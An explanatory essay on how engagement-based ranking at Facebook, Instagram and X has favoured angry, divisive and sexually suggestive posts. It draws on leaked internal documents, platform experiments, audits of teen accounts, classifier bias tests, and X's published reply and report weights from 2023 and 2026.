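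In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. This does not mean that most posts that made people angry were false or toxic. One employee pointed out that posts that provoke anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding posts for angry reactions. In 2018 it lowered the weight of every reaction from five to four. In 2019 staff proposed giving "angry", "wow" and "haha" the weight of a like or none at all, because they were more common on toxic posts and misinformation. At the last minute, Facebook dropped the plan to do this worldwide. An employee wrote that "the voice of caution won out" by not distinguishing between emotions. In 2020, after research showed that users consistently disliked getting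 angry reactions on their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5. That September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

For the last step, staff consulted the communications department on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", according to a proposal from July 2020.

Once the weight was zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, according to company data scientists. Users were just as active as before, so Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off.

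Facebook may have had little to lose by no longer counting angry reactions, because people seldom used them. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At five points for each angry or "love" reaction and one for each like, angry reactions would have produced about 2 billion points a week, "love" reactions 55 billion and likes 63 billion. Facebook could therefore stop counting angry reactions with little effect on total points, and still affect the few posts that attracted most of them.

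The result is weak evidence that Facebook could have cut the weight of comments with as little loss. In the example, suppose all the reactions to the puppy post are "love" and all those to the mayor post are "angry". With the September 2020 weights for reactions and the other points unchanged, the puppy post scores 250 and the mayor post 530. The mayor post still ranks higher because of the points from its comments.

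Facebook also tried to correct the ranking by demoting harmful posts and posts that came close to breaking its rules. It could halve a post's score, which pushed most posts far down the feed. The average score was a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. A post with a billion points would stay at the top even after its score was halved, so demotion failed on the posts that the formula favoured most. One employee wrote that it was a "scary thought" that "civic demotions" were not working.

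Other very high weights caused similar trouble. Facebook let the weight for live video rise as high as 600 to encourage the format, which helped several poor videos spread extremely fast. It capped the weight at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Until late 2020, a comment containing only a full stop was worth 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed.

### What publishers and parties posted

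People who posted for a living soon learned which posts earned points. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. In many of the comments, people attacked BuzzFeed or argued about race. News videos and articles about animals or self-care had trouble spreading. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

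Political parties described the same pressure to Facebook researchers, who wrote a report on it in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

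These accounts come from people with an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its insults. Still, Facebook's own analysis partly supports them. In November 2018 a company researcher found that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the pattern held for 13 other popular publishers. This does not prove that the points were the cause, since a provocative article might attract both clicks and abuse under any ranking, but it does mean that publishers had a reason to provoke their readers.

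Evidence from outside the company is suggestive at best. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* covers a 2022 study of posts by local US parties. In the first half of 2019, total shares of Republican posts doubled compared with shares of Democratic posts, although the Democrats posted more often. The researchers thought it "possible" that Facebook's ranking was responsible, but the shift began in late 2018, many months after Facebook introduced MSI.

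A standard A/B test would miss most of this effect. Before the launch, Facebook tested three versions of the new points on some of its users, but publishers had little reason to change their posts for such a small audience. After the launch they had a strong reason to, and they wrote the same posts for everyone. Users Facebook kept on the old ranking for comparison would therefore also have seen angrier posts, and the difference between the groups would have understated the harm.

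Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues more broadly that people who post learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available for anyone to see.

### How Facebook decided what to launch

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on the quality and trustworthiness of content, proposed several remedies. One concerned "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that raised a post's score if people were likely to comment on it or share it further down a chain of reshares. This favoured posts that travelled far from the people who wrote them, and Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshares.

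Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for posts about politics and health also reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but with a condition that she recorded in an April 2020 memo: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

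MSI was thus both the objective that caused the problem and a test that any remedy had to pass. In the invented example, showing the puppy post 1,000 times in place of the mayor post would lose 400 points, even if every user preferred the puppy. A remedy that reduced angry arguments would almost inevitably reduce the number of comments, and so would look like damage to the product.

Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement, describes how the company set up such a test. The team wanted tools to limit inflammatory posts during crises in countries at risk of violence. One tool slowed posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, another demoted posts that had passed through at least two reshares, and a third removed downstream MSI for all subjects. None of them required software to judge what a post said, which was useful in countries where Facebook's classifiers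 missed many political posts.

The test was to run for a month in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. Three percent of users there would be divided among the three tools, and 1 percent would be a control group. The team planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, and also "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". A session is counted each time someone opens Facebook. The team therefore had to report how even a tool for preventing violence affected visits, though this does not mean that a drop in visits would have blocked the tool.

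Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) give the clearest case of growth limiting a safety measure in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. Facebook had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to answer "bad for the world" for posts that reached many people. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then demoted those posts.

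The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. Staff wrote in a summary that Roose and colleagues reviewed, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this second version, which left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

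Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent, but the summary gives the fall in sessions as the reason for trying a different approach. Roose and colleagues do not report how large the fall was, so readers cannot tell whether Facebook gave up a large improvement to avoid a tiny loss. It is also unclear whether the loss would have lasted, since Facebook's test of a feed with fewer quality terms had looked good only at first.

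The team's first proposals reduced visits, but the version that Facebook approved did not. In effect, the company accepted users' judgement of what was bad for the world only as far as it could without losing visits. The survey and the model did not show how many visits Facebook should give up for a better feed.

Political concerns were also an obstacle. Facebook had developed "correct the record", a tool to tell people when they had interacted with false news. Another tool would have demoted "hate bait", posts that provoke hateful comments without quite breaking the rules. People with knowledge of the discussions told Roose and colleagues that policy executives blocked the first and restricted the second because both would mostly affect right-wing publishers and their readers. Gizmodo found the same fear of being accused of political bias in internal papers about other changes to the News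 Feed.

Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed this. He said that "correct the record" had worked less well than Facebook hoped, and that if the other tool covered pages, hostile users could sabotage a page by filling it with toxic comments. The second objection is serious. Although rewarding comments gives publishers a reason to provoke them, any penalty for hateful comments gives people a way to attack publishers they dislike.

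In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw ranking, said the drawbacks of relying on engagement for such subjects had come to outweigh the benefits.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook maintained that the 2018 change served its stated purpose. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company's 2021 memo to staff, says that research on well-being motivated the change and that people saw more posts from friends, family and groups. It acknowledges that they also became more likely to see posts by a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. Some internal evidence supports the benefits. Hagey and Horwitz cite a memo which found that content from close connections was more trustworthy and that users considered it more meaningful.

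The staff memo also argues that Facebook is not the main cause of political polarization. Polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media, and it has fallen in some countries where many people use Facebook. False and divisive posts also circulate on WhatsApp, which does not rank messages. These are good arguments against blaming one company for a divided society, but they do not address the narrower finding by Facebook's own staff that the points favoured negative and sensational posts. The memo adds that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen to about 0.05 percent, but that figure excludes posts that enrage people without being hate speech.

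Facebook's *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) describes other measures the company had taken. Facebook labeled and demoted posts that its fact-checkers, more than 60 partners working in over 50 languages, found to be false. Staff also vetted new products before launch in a process called "eat your veggies".

### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 election campaign, Meta and a group of academics tested the effect of not ranking the feed by predicted engagement. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen American volunteers on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranking. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23.

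People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes an internal presentation from 2018 that agrees with this. The presentation's author wrote that "usage and engagement immediately drops" wherever Facebook turns ranking off.

*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Facebook's chronological feed cut the share of uncivil content by almost half but raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. It also showed more political content. After three months, though, the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, views on issues or affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters).

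Two related experiments on Facebook did not detectably change polarization. One removed all reshared posts, which reduced political news and content from untrustworthy sources. The other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Political news is a small part of what people see on Facebook, and opinions are hard to shift during a presidential campaign.

These results count against the idea that a different feed would quickly make its users less partisan. They are less informative about the 2018 points. Facebook cut the angry reaction to zero points at about the time the experiments began, so the usual feed no longer used the original values. Everyone outside the experiments also kept a ranked feed, so publishers and parties had the same reasons to post as before. Iyer notes that even volunteers with a chronological feed saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked.

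The usual feed also changed during the experiment, because Facebook introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud. One measure gave more weight to a hidden score for the quality of news publishers, which made mainstream outlets such as CNN more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees asked to keep this "nicer news feed", but Rosen said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent.

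*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argues that the measures made Facebook's ranking look better than it normally was. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues calculated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent after the election.

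If the emergency measures caused that whole fall and did not affect the chronological feed, the ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content would have been 1/0.76 times as large without them. That share would still have been lower than the chronological feed's, but by about 22 percent instead of 41. The true correction is probably smaller, because the fall began on November 3 and covered only the last seven of the experiment's 13 weeks. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

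Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results, but had not mentioned the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the measures publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta said it had been open about them. The dispute is mainly about what people saw, and it gives no direct reason to think that the volunteers' attitudes changed after all.

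Other experiments have found effects on attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the ranking of posts hostile to the other party, which altered how people felt about its supporters (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Clementson cites a 2026 experiment on X in which the ranked feed shifted some political opinions compared with a chronological one. Targeting hostile posts may have a stronger effect than removing ranking altogether. On Facebook, removing ranking reduced uncivil posts but increased untrustworthy ones.

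None of these experiments measured how a ranking changes what people post. To measure that, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language and compare what publishers and parties wrote before and after. Facebook came close in 2018, when it relied less on MSI in 11 countries than elsewhere. It did not choose those countries at random, but comparing party posts there with those in Poland or Spain would be better evidence than the parties' own estimates.

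## Sexually suggestive posts on Instagram and Facebook

In November 2018, ten months after Facebook adopted its points for comments and reactions, Mark Zuckerberg described a more general problem with ranking by engagement. He wrote in a note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, that the closer a post comes to the limit of what Facebook allows, the more people engage with it on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". One of his examples was photos close to nudity, with revealing clothing or sexually suggestive positions. The Dutch Ministry of Health (2020) released the full text, which a Facebook employee had sent to officials.

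### Why a small demotion can fail

Engagement rises as posts come closer to breaking Facebook's rules, then drops to zero past the limit, where Facebook removes them. Zuckerberg wanted to reverse this pattern so that engagement would fall as posts neared the limit. Facebook trained software to detect borderline posts, and the closer a post came to the limit, the fewer people would see it. Creators would then have no reason to make posts that nearly break the rules.

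The demotion has to be large enough to cancel the extra engagement. In this invented example, a harmless post has a ranking score of 100, and posts closer to the limit score higher unless Facebook demotes them. The last column shows the scores after a demotion that grows as posts get closer to the limit, with the size of each cut in brackets.

| Closeness to the limit | No demotion | Score halved above 70% | Graduated demotion |
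|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 (no cut) |
| 25% | 110 | 110 | 99 (10%) |
| 50% | 130 | 130 | 91 (30%) |
| 75% | 170 | 85 | 68 (60%) |
| 95% | 250 | 125 | 50 (80%) |

Halving the score of every post above 70 percent still leaves a post near the limit with a higher score than a harmless one, 125 to 100. It also creates a new cutoff at 70 percent, so a post at 69 percent keeps its full score, which is the highest in that column.

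At every step, the graduated demotion lowers a post's score by more than closeness raises it. The final score is e × m, where e is the post's predicted engagement and m is the share of its score that remains after the demotion, so the final score falls only if m shrinks by a larger factor than e grows. The post at 95 percent has 2.5 times the engagement of a harmless post, so a cut of less than 60 percent would still leave it ahead.

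Zuckerberg also considered a stricter limit. If Facebook banned everything above 75 percent, someone who used to post at 95 percent could post at 74 percent instead and again have the most engaging kind of photo allowed. Zuckerberg thought the pattern would appear wherever Facebook drew the line, in which case photos at 74 percent might eventually score 250. If engagement depends only on how much skin a photo shows, the top score would fall to about 170. Either way, creators would still gain by approaching the limit, and Facebook would have banned many photos that few people object to.

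Even a steep demotion only works on posts the software detects. If the software detects three-quarters of the posts at 95 percent, the whole group averages 100 (three score 50 for every one that scores 250), the same as harmless posts. If it detects fewer, racy photos again score higher on average than harmless posts.

Personalisation also weakens a demotion, because a demoted racy photo can still rank first for the people most drawn to it. It weakened Meta's surcharge on suspected scams in a similar way.

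Zuckerberg planned to apply the demotion by default but let people turn it off. Meta has since adopted personalised ranking, which makes borderline content less visible to "those who prefer not to see it". This spares people who dislike racy photos but gives up part of the original aim, because a creator whose followers enjoy such photos loses little reach and has much the same reason to post them as before.

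### Did Instagram favour photos that showed skin?

In early 2020, the research group AlgorithmWatch and the European Data Journalism Network tested whether Instagram favoured revealing photos. Volunteers installed a browser add-on that opened Instagram at regular intervals and recorded the posts at the top of their feeds. They followed professionals, mostly in food, travel, fitness, fashion and beauty, who used Instagram to find customers. If showing skin did not affect a post's ranking, revealing photos should have made up about the same share of the posts the volunteers saw as of the posts the professionals published.

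Kayser-Bril, in *Undress or fail*, reports that posts with pictures of women in bikinis or underwear were 54 percent more likely to appear in Instagram feeds than expected from their share of posts. Posts with pictures of bare-chested men were 28 percent more likely to appear, and those with pictures of food or landscapes were about 60 percent less likely.

Schacht (2020) analyzed the project's data in *Undress or fail*, also using Google's "racy" rating. Of 1,831 posts with photos, 38.5 percent were rated racy, but these made up 48.3 percent of the 2,924 appearances of photo posts in volunteers' feeds. On average, a racy post appeared 2.0 times and any other photo post 1.3 times.

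Facebook called the research "flawed in a number of ways" and said that Instagram ranks posts by each user's interests, not by "arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". Both sides could be right, because a value model with no term for swimwear can still favour posts that show it if they have a higher predicted chance of a like. Kayser-Bril also found a 2015 Facebook patent that lists the "state of undress" of people in a photo among the signals that could help predict engagement. Companies patent many methods they never use, so the patent shows only that Facebook's engineers had thought of using this signal.

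The sample is a more serious weakness. Only 26 volunteers contributed data, and a few of them supplied much of it. Among those with enough data to examine separately, about a third did not show the pattern. The volunteers also saw the same few hundred posts about six times each. Schacht's significance test counted each appearance of a post as separate evidence, so it probably overstated the certainty of the result. The study is reasonable evidence that most of these volunteers saw more skin than the people they followed had posted, but weak evidence about Instagram as a whole.

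Zuckerberg's demotion could still have been working despite this result. A picture of a food writer in a bikini may be so far from the limit that the demotion would be slight or absent, and the extra likes would still count. One food entrepreneur told Kayser-Bril that few of her 53,000 followers seemed to see her pictures unless she posed in swimwear. Four of her seven most-liked recent posts showed her in a bikini. Those posts may have collected more likes because her followers preferred them, or because Instagram showed them to more people.

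### Test accounts set to age 13

Instagram's short-video feed, Reels, recommends videos from accounts the viewer doesn't follow. Under Meta's guidelines, these recommendations should not include sexually suggestive material for users of any age. In January 2024, the company promised teenagers a more age-appropriate experience.

The Wall Street Journal and Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, tested this in the first half of 2024 with new accounts whose stated age was 13. The accounts followed nobody, searched for nothing and pressed no buttons. They skipped videos about comedy, cars or stunts and finished any that showed women dancing or posing suggestively.

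The Wall Street Journal's *Instagram Recommends Sexual Videos to Accounts for 13-Year-Olds, Tests Show* (2024) reports that Instagram showed the test accounts moderately racy videos from the start. Performers who sell sexual content began to appear in as little as three minutes, and promotions for them dominated the feeds in less than 20 minutes. The Christian Post's *Instagram Reels exposing kids to ‘overtly sexual content’ next to Disney ads* describes an earlier Journal experiment, in which accounts that followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other teenage or younger influencers also received sexual videos made by adults.

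A filter that misses very little can still leave enough suggestive videos to fill a teenager's feed. Suppose Instagram has a million such videos and its software blocks 99 percent of them for teenagers. The remaining 10,000 would be a tiny part of what an average teenager could see. But the ranking system favors whatever a viewer watches to the end, so it can concentrate these videos in one account's feed.

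Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, called the test "an artificial experiment that doesn't match the reality of how teens use Instagram". The test shows how Instagram responded to a curious teenager, though like other sock puppet tests, it can't show what a typical user sees. Former employees told the Journal that Meta's safety staff had run similar tests in 2021 with comparable results. In an internal analysis from 2022, staff found that teenagers saw three times as many rule-breaking posts with nudity as users over 30. They suggested a separate recommendation system for teenagers as the most effective remedy, but Meta did not pursue it.

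Teenage accounts on TikTok and Snapchat that behaved in the same way did not get such feeds, although both apps also filter videos and then personalise the rest. A TikTok engineer attributed the difference to stricter standards for minors and a greater willingness to block harmless videos by mistake. On Instagram, Edelson's adult and teenage accounts saw videos from sellers of sexual content at similar rates. The contrast between the apps suggests that Meta could have protected teenagers better with existing methods if it had been willing to block more harmless videos by mistake.

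### Instagram's settings for teenagers in 2025 and 2026

Meta began moving teenagers into restricted Teen Accounts in September 2024. The following spring, five testers aged 18 to 22 each used one for up to an hour a day over two weeks. All five accounts received sexual content, according to Accountable Tech's *Scary Feeds*.

The amounts varied widely among testers, however. One tester flagged a single sexual video in two weeks. Another, whose account followed only ten of the most popular people and pages on Instagram, estimated that about 80 percent of the feed consisted of crude sex jokes or posts about relationships. The testers also decided for themselves what counted as harmful, disturbing or obscene.

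Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes a larger series of tests, covering 47 safety tools. Fairplay campaigns for stricter laws on children's safety online, but independent researchers took part in the testing. The testers judged that only eight of the tools worked as advertised. Another eight, the tools for sensitive content, all had serious flaws or no longer existed. Test accounts still received graphic sexual descriptions and brief nudity, and pressing "not interested" made no significant difference to what Instagram recommended. Meta dismissed the findings as "dangerously speculative", the San Antonio Observer reported.

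In October 2025 Meta announced new default Instagram settings for users under 18, based on the standards for films suitable from age 13. *Instagram Teen Accounts Will Be Inspired by 13+ Movie Ratings Criteria* (Meta, 2025) says that teenagers should no longer see unsuitable posts, even from people they follow, and can't follow accounts that regularly share them. Some suggestive content may still appear, as it does in such films. Meta later added that it had not worked with the Motion Picture Association, the American film industry group behind the ratings, and that the association does not rate Instagram posts or endorse the settings.

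Meta also collected more than three million ratings of real posts from parents around the world and used them to refine its guidelines on where the limit should be. When it then asked British and American parents to review posts that Instagram had recommended to teenagers, most parents objected to fewer than 2 percent of them.

That figure is only partly reassuring. A post counts as acceptable even if 45 percent of parents consider it unsuitable. A teenager who sees 200 recommended posts a day could still see up to four that most parents reject. The figure is also an average, so some accounts could be shown far more such posts, like the Journal's, where nearly everything was racy.

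Campaign Asia's *Meta rolls out global 13+ content restrictions for teens* reports that Meta has made its 13+ content restrictions the default for teenagers worldwide on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. Bell (2026) reports in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out of the Instagram* that American teenagers have also been able to opt out of Instagram's algorithm since December 2026, under a settlement with US states.

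*More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*, by Duffy, describes a June 2026 audit by researchers at New York University and Northeastern. They judged that 66 percent of the 29 Instagram features they tested failed, either because they did not work or because a child would struggle to find them. Meta called the report "fundamentally flawed" and said teenagers were seeing less sensitive content. The audit cannot settle whether they were, because it tested features rather than measuring what posts teenagers saw.

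### How software judges raciness

These demotions and filters rely on image classifiers. To build one, a company pays people to label many pictures, and the software learns which visual patterns go with each label. Google's classifier rates how likely a picture is to be racy on a five-point scale, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

Such a rating is a poor measure of how close a picture comes to breaking a platform's rules, because those rules can depend on why someone posted the picture. Meta, for example, restricts some images of female breasts but allows images of breastfeeding, protests and mastectomy scars.

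Pulitzer Center's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) reprints an investigation in which two Guardian journalists ran hundreds of photos through classifiers sold by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They found that the software tended to rate women as racier than men in comparable photos. Microsoft's classifier gave these results:

| Photo | Score |
|---|---|
| Two women in underwear | 96% racy |
| Two men in underwear | 14% racy |
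| A pregnant belly | 90% sexually suggestive |
| A demonstration of a breast examination | 82% explicitly sexual |
| A bare-chested man in long trousers | Under 22% racy |
| The same man wearing a bra | 97% racy |
| The same man with a bra held beside him | 99% racy |

Google's classifier also gave the breast examination its highest rating for raciness, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity". The photos with the bra are especially informative because they show the same man. The software seems to have learned to rate a bra as racy, whether or not anyone is wearing it.

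Margaret Mitchell, a former co-head of Google's Ethical AI research group, suspected that straight men had labelled the training pictures and saw exercise as fitness when men did it but as racy when women did. The labellers may also have come from a more conservative country than the people in the photos. Nobody outside the companies could check either explanation.

Striking examples don't show how often the software makes such mistakes. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the company had found no sign in its initial results that false alarms were more common for women. Meta declined to comment, and the journalists did not test its software, so the scores are weak evidence of error rates on Instagram.

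The journalists posted the photos on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. In one hour, the picture of women in underwear got 8 views and the picture of men got 655. The gap is large, but a single pair of posts can't prove that LinkedIn demoted the photo of the women, and LinkedIn did not confirm that it had.

Bias in these classifiers also affects the AlgorithmWatch study. Google's software rated 42.1 percent of the women's posts as racy and 26.5 percent of the men's, and some of that difference may be the classifier's error. But Schacht used the same ratings for what people posted and for what volunteers saw, and an error that affects both equally can't explain why racy posts appeared more often in the feeds.

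### Who pays for mistakes

A harmless photo that is wrongly demoted can end up with a lower score than a racy one. In the invented table, an 80 percent cut lowers the score of the post at 95 percent from 250 to 50. If the software mistakes a harmless photo with a score of 100 for one of these posts, the same cut lowers its score to 20. The harmless photo ends up lower because it never had the extra engagement that the demotion is meant to cancel.

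Bec Wood, a photographer in Perth, Australia, told the Guardian that her business depended entirely on Instagram. She photographs pregnancy, breastfeeding and other moments between mothers and children. Instagram removed some of her pictures and kept others off the Explore page, where new customers might have found her. She began covering nipples in her photos, although she had taken up this work to resist pressure on women to look a certain way.

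Carolina Are, who teaches pole dancing and researches content moderation, found in 2019 that her pictures did not appear on Explore or under the hashtag #FemaleFitness. Under #MaleFitness, she said, "it was all oily dudes and they were fine". Kayser-Bril mentions a similar case in which a yoga teacher's ad was refused for "profanity" because of a picture of her in a yoga pose.

These losses are the downside of TikTok's caution. A company can protect teenagers better if it accepts blocking more harmless posts by mistake, but creators then lose reach. They lose less if the company applies the stricter standard only to teenagers' accounts, since Wood's customers are adults.

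### A moderate remedy or hidden censorship

Zuckerberg presented demotion as a way to discourage provocative posts without banning them. People who look for such a post can still find it. Many users say they dislike borderline posts even though they click on them, so demotion may also bring the feed closer to what they say they want. Without this option, a company would have to remove more posts or let the most provocative ones reach the most people.

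Many creators see it differently, and call an unannounced demotion a "shadowban". Leon Derczynski, a computer scientist who studies online harm, objected that the people affected "will never find out about it" and have no say in it. A creator whose views suddenly fall can't tell whether the platform demoted the photo or viewers found it dull. Some of the people Kayser-Bril interviewed would speak only anonymously because they feared Facebook would punish them with a shadowban. Petra de Sutter, who chaired the European Parliament's consumer protection committee, thought that fear was overblown.

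Removing a post is harsher than demoting it, but removal can be easier to challenge because users might never learn that a post was quietly demoted. The Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's decisions, considered two posts from India and Brazil that Meta had removed. One raised awareness of a problem, and the other showed the outline of a body through clothing, which the rules permit. The users had appealed without success, but after the Board took up the cases, Meta admitted its mistakes and restored both posts with age limits and warning screens.

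A company has a reason to keep its demotion rules vague, because creators who knew that demotion began at 70 percent could post at 69. But this argument is strongest for a sudden cut, like the one that halves scores in the table. Under a graduated demotion, every step towards the limit reduces reach, so creators who know the rule gain nothing by going closer. Meta could also tell people about individual demotions without publishing the whole rule. Instagram has sometimes done this, as when it told Wood that certain photos could stay on her profile but would not appear on Explore.

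## X: published weights and a learned ranking model

X, the social network called Twitter until July 2023, published its own weights in 2023 and again in August 2026, whereas Facebook's points became public through a leak. Between those dates, X rebuilt the software behind its "For You" feed around one large learned model. Comparing the two versions shows which decisions X handed to the model and which its employees kept.

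### One post under the 2023 weights

Twitter released much of its ranking code on March 31, 2023. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. The formula was an ordinary value model, with a learned prediction and a weight for each action.

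Partridge's *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works* (2026) lists the weights for likes, reposts and replies. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights for reports and for negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested". The table applies these weights to an invented post that accuses a senator of treason. The real system does this sum for one viewer at a time, but the table shows totals per 1,000 showings because they are easier to read.

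| Action | Weight | Expected number per 1,000 showings | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| Repost | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 20 | 270 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 2 | 150 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 2 | −148 |
| Report | −369 | 0.1 | −36.9 |
| Total | | | 265.1 |

Replies account for 420 of the post's 450 positive points. Each reply is worth 27 likes, close to the 30 that Facebook gave a "significant" comment in 2018. Reports have the largest negative weight. If the expected number of reports rose from 0.1 to about 0.8 per 1,000 showings, the post's total score would fall to zero.

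The number 27 has caused some confusion. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives a reply the weight of 27 reposts, which was correct for the first file Twitter published. Twitter then halved the reply weight to 13.5, which is 27 times the weight of a like.

### What X handed to the model in 2026

X published the code of its new system on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The system uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. X adapted this transformer from Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

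X (2026) says in its documentation that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that engineers define, such as a count of how often someone has liked an author's posts. The transformer instead receives a record of what the user liked, replied to and shared, and learns which parts help predict the user's next action.

In the May 2026 version, the transformer predicts 15 actions for each post, and a separate value model still combines the predictions in a weighted sum. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights.

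X's 2023 formula already used predictions, and the new version changed how X makes them. Some accounts of this change are misleading. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the old version scored posts by the likes and shares they had received, while the new one relies on predictions (Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026)).

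X withheld the weights in January "for security reasons", and the May documentation omits them. X published them on August 13. Social Media Today reported the main ones, and Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) has a longer list. The next table applies them to the treason post and to an invented map of road closures. Per 1,000 showings, the map gets 60 likes, 15 reposts, 4 replies and an average of 0.5 "not interested" responses. Six people copy the map's link, compared with one for the treason post.

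| Action | August 2026 weight | Treason post | Road map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20 | 30 |
| Repost | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Reply | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 | −21.6 |
| Report | −234 | −23.4 | 0 |
| Total | | 40.2 | 163.4 |

Under the 2023 weights, the map would have scored 99.5 if its author had engaged with one reply in eight, and the treason post would have easily outscored it. The map now scores higher, and would do so even if nobody copied either link. This is mainly because X cut the weight of a reply, and Foreground Digital's list includes no extra points for replies that the author engages with.

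The order changes again when the author and viewer follow each other. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's analysis of the August code, reports that X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts in this case. This makes a reply worth 20, so the treason post scores 340.2 and the map 223.4. Facebook's points also gave the least protection against quarrels between friends.

The formula uses the model's predictions of what you will do and doesn't count the likes and reports a post has already received. The penalty for a report is 234 and the weight for a like is 0.5, so a 0.1 percent chance that you will report a post cancels a 46.8 percent chance that you will like it. The size of the penalties led some users to claim that one report cancels 468 likes, but that ratio applies only to predicted actions.

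According to a comment in the code, the weights also account for how often people take each action, since a rare action would otherwise hardly affect the score. This makes the weights hard to interpret as judgements. A block subtracts 31.2 points and a "not interested" subtracts 43.2, but X may not consider a block the milder complaint. A weight affects the ranking in the same way whatever the reason for it, and one expected copied link adds as much to the score as almost 40 expected likes.

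X also kept a number of hand-made rules, despite the talk of eliminating them. The system multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author. When several posts by the same author are candidates, the second keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third 43.75 percent. The system can raise one post from a little-known author to around fifteenth place. Separate rules determine whether X may show a post at all, and these are stricter for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

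The transformer thus took over the forecasts, while people at X still set the exchange rates.

### What the ranked feed amplified

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of Twitter's feed done a few weeks before the company published its formula. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking chose for each user, and the researchers separately collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed.

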